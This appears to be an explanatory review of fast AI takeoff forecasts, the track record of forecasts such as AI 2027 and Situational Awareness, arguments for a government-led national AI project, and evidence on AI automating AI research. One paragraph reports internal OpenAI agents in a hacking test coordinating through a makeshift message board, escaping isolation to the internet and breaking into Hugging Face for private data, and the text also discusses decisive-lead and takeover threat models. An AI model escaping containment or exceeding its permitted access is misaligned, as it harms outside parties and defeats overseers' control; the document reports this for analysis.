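# How credible are predictions of fast AI takeoff and calls for a government-led national AI project?

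## What is being claimed, and how are the two claims connected?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability at most intellectual work to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that AI companies are handing more and more of their own research to AI, and that once AI does all of it, each generation could build a better successor sooner than people would have. Some of these researchers, and some officials, conclude that there should be a national AI project, meaning a programme, directed, owned or consolidated by a government, to build advanced AI. Only writing rules for private companies does not count. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War.

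The forecast of a fast AI takeoff can be right even if the proposal for a government-led national project is wrong, and vice versa, because the first is about technology and the second is about institutions. Widely read works such as *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, present the two as one story, which makes it hard to see that they are separate claims.

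### When, how long and how suddenly

People arguing about takeoff often mix up questions of date, duration and shape. The date is usually when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Duration is the time from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all such work. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year and superintelligence a generation after that. So evidence that AGI is near is not, by itself, evidence that takeoff will be short.

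The shape of progress is a separate matter. Progress might jump, so that one month's best system has no useful forerunner, or it might speed up continuously, with each system a little better than the last and arriving after a shorter gap. Continuous progress can still be fast. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is very steep. Continuous progress can also feel sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

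People looking at the same AI systems may disagree even about whether takeoff has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general.

### Compute, algorithms and the two lives of a model

To train a model, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it does well on a vast supply of examples and exercises. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. Long runs can last three months or more. Afterwards the company runs the finished model, a stage called inference, and it can run many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers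 could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

Compute is the computing power a company uses to train models, test ideas and run finished models, all of which draw on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. On one simple measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, the paper reports a 700-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2026, which works out to a doubling about every nine months.

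Better algorithms can substitute for more chips, and a company can start using them almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years. The case for fast takeoff therefore now centres on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in chips or human staff.

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" in different senses. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time, and call the more modest case "self-sustaining acceleration". "Recursive self-improvement" is an even looser term. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it to any process in which AI helps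 to build better AI, even if humans do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out, so a company that announces it may be reporting very little progress.

### From Good to Christiano

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is a better builder than the last.

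The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because progress could slow down even if machines did all the designing, as Cunningham and colleagues show. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or research may stall for lack of something that intelligence can't supply, such as computing time for experiments. Much depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates itself; if it is below 1, the acceleration dies away.

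In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky argued that for nearly all of history, the process that produces improvements has itself stayed almost the same. Evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but science has not yet rebuilt the brain. An AI that could redesign itself would remove that limit, and he expected its progress to be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

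Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools, and then use those to make better tools still. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 the team showed an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of makers and users, so a small team rarely gets far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's process was not recursive enough, because better tools did little to improve the minds that made them.

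Hanson also expected major change this century, though. Yudkowsky took Hanson's extrapolation from earlier economic transitions to imply an economy that doubles every month. Much of their disagreement was over whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, and the same question arises when governments get involved.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, put labels on the durations in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, so a takeoff of six months would be only moderate on Bostrom's scale. The model behind the labels is a fraction:

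rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of that effort comes from the AI itself, so optimisation power grows with the AI's ability.

It is uncertain how near the crossover is. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of Google making web search 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement would come hardly any sooner. A commenter on the guide adds that developers will probably have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or feeding in the whole internet, before they reach human-level AI.

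In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by economic growth rather than by the capabilities of the machine. He argued that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year.

"Slow" is a misleading name for this. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years would take about 19% a year, and a doubling within twelve months could follow soon after. Christiano expected the most powerful AI to emerge in a world that weaker AI had already made strange. Christiano contrasted this with a leap from 3% annual growth to 3,000% that never passes through 30%, but still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Past growth has mostly followed the slow pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked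 for exceptions, meaning times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another in the six millennia before that, and none since.

Christiano argued that someone always builds a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the thing itself, and that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the second claim in a written exchange. Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness throughout its development, so its usefulness should rise smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows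 that a small change in design can unlock many abilities at once.

Yudkowsky also expected regulators to keep moderately capable AI out of most of the economy, so that growth would stay ordinary until the world abruptly ended. Christiano's measure has a problem even without that pessimistic view. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and yet make up too small a share of output to affect the total until it was about to transform everything. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy instead measured the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. That period starts well before AGI, so two forecasters who both predict a three-year takeoff may be measuring different things.

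### The five premises

None of this yet implies a government programme. Written out in full, the argument that connects the forecast to the proposal looks like this:

1. AI will soon automate AI research.
2. Progress will then accelerate sharply.
3. A small lead will become a decisive one.
4. Private companies cannot secure or govern such a system.
5. A state project would do better.

The forecast of fast takeoff needs only the first two. Someone can accept both and get off at any later stop.

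The argument that faster AI research would widen a lead is partly arithmetic. If a rival trails by three months and research speeds up tenfold for everyone, that gap would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks a widening gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

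But the arithmetic assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In the 2008 debate, Hanson said a winner's margin is larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices or when each win makes the next easier, and smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need one another's products. A software-driven explosion could produce a large or small margin, since an algorithm is quick to exploit but also easy to copy. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

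A lead in intelligence must also turn into control over the world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that a superintelligent system must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and then quickly convert that knowledge into control. Luuk simulated agents that advance by testing hypotheses. Even an agent that chose hypotheses perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were quick. Luuk built a hundredfold difference in testing time into the model, so the numbers illustrate the argument more than they support it. Luuk also grants that testing slows agents much less in purely digital domains, a large exception that includes cyber operations, the example Chan and colleagues chose.

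If the lead did turn out to be decisive, whether companies could handle it would depend on their security and oversight, and their record is not reassuring. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Still, companies that fail under today's rules might cope under stricter ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to gain visibility into automated research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. A legislature could do all of this while leaving the laboratories in private hands.

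The final premise compares a government project with companies, so showing that companies do badly does not settle it. Supporters of a state project can say that a government has intelligence services to guard its secrets and is accountable to voters. But a government laboratory would run the same sort of systems and face the same unsolved problem of overseeing them. It would also place those systems under the institution that already commands the police and the army. Chan and colleagues fear that checks on power, including those between branches of government, could weaken. They also warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

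A fast takeoff would strengthen the case for drastic action but leave governments no time to organise it, whereas a slow one would give them plenty of warning and time to try milder measures. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that decisions in a fast takeoff will come far faster than human institutions can normally make them, and founding a large public programme is one of the slower things institutions do. Anyone who wants a national project because of fast takeoff therefore has to support starting it early, while the evidence for fast takeoff is still incomplete.

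Other people support a national project for reasons that don't depend on a fast takeoff and would still hold if *r* were well below 1. A government may dislike relying on a handful of firms for a technology its armed forces use. It may want university scientists to have computing power that only companies can now afford, or believe that public money should buy a public asset. The congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI framed it as a race with China, and states can race over a technology that improves at an ordinary pace.

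## What have forecasters predicted, and how have their predictions fared?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* gave dates for their forecasts, so anyone can check them against events. Both predicted that AI would take over AI research around 2027, with superintelligence soon after.

### Counting powers of ten

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each increasing by a factor of about three (half an order of magnitude) a year. Forecasters multiply the two to get "effective compute". Aschenbrenner added a gain that is harder to measure, "unhobbling", which comes from letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by reasoning at length or operating a computer.

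Aschenbrenner argued that models advanced from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright secondary-school pupil between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He extended the trends to the end of 2027 and projected that effective compute would grow by another three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of five, or a factor of 100,000. He concluded that a second jump of similar size was likely and would produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. He thought huge numbers of copies of that model could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

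The growth rates are the best-supported part of the forecast. The school comparison has no units, so the count doesn't show that the next factor of 100,000 would produce a researcher rather than a system that does better on exams. The takeoff at the end requires algorithmic progress to become about ten times as fast, so it isn't an extrapolation of the existing trend.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post from mid-2026, rated three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade. A comment on another evaluation, *How did Leo do*, puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen only three to six months behind the frontier, and lists AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project as still open. The error about open models matters for the argument about a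 decisive lead, because a leader's advantage shrinks when its methods keep appearing in free models.

### A takeoff month by month

Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, wrote *AI 2027* with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group he founded. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, where AI nearly doubles the pace of software research by the end of 2026. In March 2027 the company has an AI that can replace its best programmers, and running many copies makes algorithmic progress about four times as fast as people alone would manage. By September a successor is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, but progress is only about 50 times as fast as with people alone, because the copies have to share the computers they need for experiments. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027.

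The scenario puts superintelligence roughly nine months after automated coding, even though it assumes that a shortage of compute wastes most of the new labour.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, although he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. These are compatible because allowing for the possibility of long delays makes the median later than the most likely year.

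Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped write *AI 2027*, so his review isn't neutral.

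### How the authors changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record of how its forecasters' views have changed. The table shows their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to November 2025 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

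| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's forecast changed most between 2018 and 2020. Since 2021, his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, so it hasn't kept moving later as the years passed.

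The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. This was mainly because the authors now expected smaller speed-ups from AI that could do only part of AI research. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The authors replied that several articles had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median, and had mistaken Lifland's settings in the model for Kokotajlo's opinion.

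The authors' beliefs also changed less than the model's forecast did. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which forecast a superhuman coder for December 2028 when his own median was 2030.

The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo changed his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. They based the changes partly on judgement and partly on new data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software task that models can complete. Kokotajlo was impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He now estimates that horizons double every four months, and at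 that rate the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about half a year.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It shortened their timelines slightly and added two methods of forecasting, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. The second, which can be done by hand, expresses the speed-up as a multiple of unaided work, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

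The predicted date depends heavily on how much AI is assumed to speed up programmers now. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at a factor of 4. With that figure and a doubling time of three and a half months, the date falls in the first half of 2027. With a factor of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and his original doubling time, it falls in spring 2030, about three years later.

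The methods based on time horizons, speed-ups and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his inputs.

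Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because if the predicted AI arrived late after new regulation, that would not show they were wrong. As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update.

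Other forecasters with detailed views also shortened their timelines. In 2026 a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised its author's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. An earlier Redwood post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gave only about a 6% chance to Anthropic's more aggressive forecast.

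The authors' forecasts of takeoff speed get less attention than their dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about a year, and Lifland's was about two. Most of the difference comes from their estimates of how fast AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthens the modelled takeoff from 1 year to 1.75. Takeoff is slower still in the August model, which includes the time needed to train a new AI model before a better algorithm has any effect.

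A takeoff of one or two years is somewhat longer than a matter of months. But the forecast measures it from automated coding, which it predicts will come before AGI, so the time from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter.

### Marking AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantitative prediction a multiplier, where 1 meant that events were keeping pace with the scenario and 0.5 meant they were moving half as fast. The 15 predictions averaged 75% of the scenario's pace, with a median of 84%. Seven of them concerned compute and would have dominated the result, so Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those. This gave 58% to 66%, and they settled on about 65%.

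AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. The forecasters graded their time-horizon prediction at 1.04 using a central run of their original model, or 0.66 using their published graph, which contained an error. They also found the race closer than they had imagined, putting the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, whereas the scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

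To turn the grade into dates, they calculated when the takeoff would happen if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace. The 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and, by the same arithmetic, end in mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the timeline this way assumes that if progress before takeoff runs at 65% of the predicted speed, takeoff will too. Nobody has tested this assumption, and all the graded predictions concern the period before takeoff. They also covered only the following nine months, a period on which optimists and sceptics often agree. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore some evidence about when automated coding will arrive, but very little about what happens afterwards.

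By August 2026 the authors had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly, and those for late-2025 compute, which had mostly done well. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress.

The AI Futures Project counted the account of mid-2026 in *AI 2027* as more of a miss. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party starts taking AGI seriously, consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring compute. The group thinks it would have heard by now if this had happened. The failed prediction concerns a government's actions rather than technology, and in the scenario Chinese centralisation puts pressure on Washington.

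Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, criticised the structure of the December 2025 model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he pointed out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the one before. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that question. The model's authors now largely agree, and in August they gave the most weight to programmers' speed-up instead.

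Kwa's alternative has eight parameters. If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly and people must do the rest, human researchers get through their work 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or twice as fast at 50% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Kwa combined this with growth in compute and diminishing returns, and the median run reached 99% automation in 2032. A much simpler model therefore also forecasts largely automated research, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa took the inputs from other models and from asking around, and calls them "basically educated guesses". His model also leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives the fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model, and he presents it only as a forecast of dates.

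### What wider panels expect

The people above chose careers working on this question, most of them because they thought AGI might come soon. Broader panels have less of this selection bias, and they predict much later dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the largest continuing panel, made up of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. It also surveys superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

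The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Including it would move the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving to roughly the later 2050s. The same experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes at all, or about one in five overall.

The question is also odd because panellists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so each was partly forecasting other people's opinions. The institute revised its first report after a critic showed that it had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind, according to a note added to its *Introducing LEAP*.

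None of this bears directly on takeoff speed, which panels have rarely asked about. AI Impacts did ask about it in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. This shows that many researchers took the idea seriously well before *AI 2027*, but judging an argument plausible is easier than committing to a date, and five years is a long time by the standards of a fast takeoff.

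METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, superforecasters raised their median estimate to 18%, while experts raised theirs only to 20.5%.

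A threefold speed-up is much smaller than the fiftyfold one in *AI 2027*, so these forecasters must have thought a takeoff like OpenBrain's even less likely before 2029. But the survey included only eight experts and ten superforecasters, and METR warns that the experts weren't representative of the field. The survey also predates the advances in coding that led other forecasters to shorten their timelines in 2026.

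The two groups disagreed more about consequences than about speed. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when asked to assume a tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took rapid acceleration to mean AGI, while many superforecasters thought that physical constraints and human intervention would limit its effects.

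Interviews show a similar split. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps programmers, then handles parts of research, then runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small and partly self-selected, since 182 people received invitations and some who accepted recommended others.

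Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know something the academics don't. But their careers and the value of their shares depend on AI's success.

### Forecasts that came too late

The wider panels have a poor record on measurable progress in AI, and they have mostly underestimated it. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. However, the test had only 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

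The institute had also found earlier that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

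People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of one forecaster's January predictions, found that several were too cautious. The forecaster had given an 80% chance that AI would not play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, but by June that prediction looked false.

Enthusiasts, by contrast, have overestimated progress. Forecasters in a 2025 survey by the AI Digest expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81%. The same people, however, underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The survey also shows that accurate short-range forecasts do little to settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people with similar benchmark forecasts can hold very different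 views about AGI timelines.

Even predictions made a year ahead often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record provides little evidence about calibration, because the predictions carried no probabilities and a bold forecaster should expect to miss often. But it is some reason for humility about detailed three-year scenarios.

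Sceptics who reject the whole idea seldom give dates, so they have less of a record to check. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that sixty years after Good's paper no machine had achieved sustained self-improvement. That was a fair description of November 2025, but *AI 2027* doesn't predict a takeoff in 2025 either, so the observation is consistent with both views. El Louadi also cites shrinking yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and gains on any such test must shrink as scores approach 100%.

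The panels' errors on benchmarks don't show that they are wrong about AGI, let alone takeoff. AI has repeatedly passed tests sooner than expected and then been less useful at work than its scores implied. Still, forecasters who have underestimated progress on nearly every measurable question should probably expect AGI somewhat sooner than they first guessed.

### How much is a matter of definition?

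The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the gap of almost seventy years came from the wording.

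Definitions explain less of the gap between the *AI 2027* forecasters and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is for automated coding and the panel's 2050 date is for AGI, so the two aren't comparable. His AGI date is a fairer comparison. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* observed that, as of August 2026, this date was less than two and a half years away, which means early 2029 at the latest. Lifland's AGI date was a few years later. The reader added that the two men's forecasts weren't converging as the dates drew nearer, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

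Each definition of AGI is stricter than the other in some respects. Kokotajlo and Lifland require AI to match top experts, while the panel requires it only to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. But the panel's AI must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It must also be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A system that a company kept to itself could therefore meet the first definition for some time without meeting the second. The panel's dates also allow for regulation and delay, which the *AI 2027* forecasts now exclude. These differences might plausibly account for several years of the gap between the forecasts, but hardly for two decades.

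The expected gap between the milestones also depends on one's view of takeoff. Kokotajlo expects AGI within about a year of automated coding, so it matters little which milestone he is asked to forecast. Someone who expects automated coding in 2030 but a slow spread of ability into law, medicine and management could forecast AGI for 2050 without disagreeing with him about programming.

The remaining disagreement is probably about how far success in software carries over to other work. One of the Redwood Research forecaster's two largest updates in 2026 concerned software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI research includes many such tasks, but it also involves choosing which experiments to run, and it may take months to find out whether those choices were right.

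## How much AI research does AI already do?

The case for a fast takeoff begins with the premise that AI will soon automate AI research. Most of the evidence on how far this has gone comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the numbers they publish measure very different things. A company can measure the share of its code that AI writes, the share of its research that AI leads, the share of tasks that an AI agent (a model that works on a computer by itself) finishes without help, or how much faster its models are improving. These measures can differ widely even when all are accurate. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code as in 2024, while its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

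### Code, and the work around it

Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic put the share for September above 90%. It also reported that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was 45 times the 2024 level.

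The share of code written by AI doesn't account for the time people spent specifying, checking and correcting that code, and it includes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The amount of code is an even worse measure, since good programmers often improve a program by deleting parts of it. According to the news site Tokenfeed, when Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code earlier in 2026, it said the figure almost certainly overstated the true gain.

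Favaro and Wright tried to measure AI's role in research as a whole in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). They divided the company's research and development into 378 task categories, and Anthropic's own models rated how far AI led the work in each. By this estimate, Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

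This is a better measure than lines of code because it also covers work such as planning and analysis. But the company being measured made the raters, which may score work like their own too generously. The total also depends on how the categories are weighted, since an hour spent choosing the next model's design may matter more than a week spent tidying data.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, by itself it implies only a modest speed-up. Thomas Kwa's formula, 1/(1 − *f*), gives a factor of 1.35 when AI does 26% of tasks (*f* = 0.26). The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

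The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that projection. Companies presumably hand over the easiest categories first, and the remaining ones may take much longer.

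### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success rates for individual kinds of work differ widely from the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching for faults while a model trains, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) therefore describes them as shaky at core programming. This weakness matters for takeoff because a company would need very efficient code of this kind to run millions of automated researchers.

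The trend in agents' success rate is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Or they may now trust agents with harder work, in which case the rate understates the improvement. In OpenAI's data on what researchers delegate, longer and higher-level tasks became more common between January and August, which suggests that researchers did start delegating harder work.

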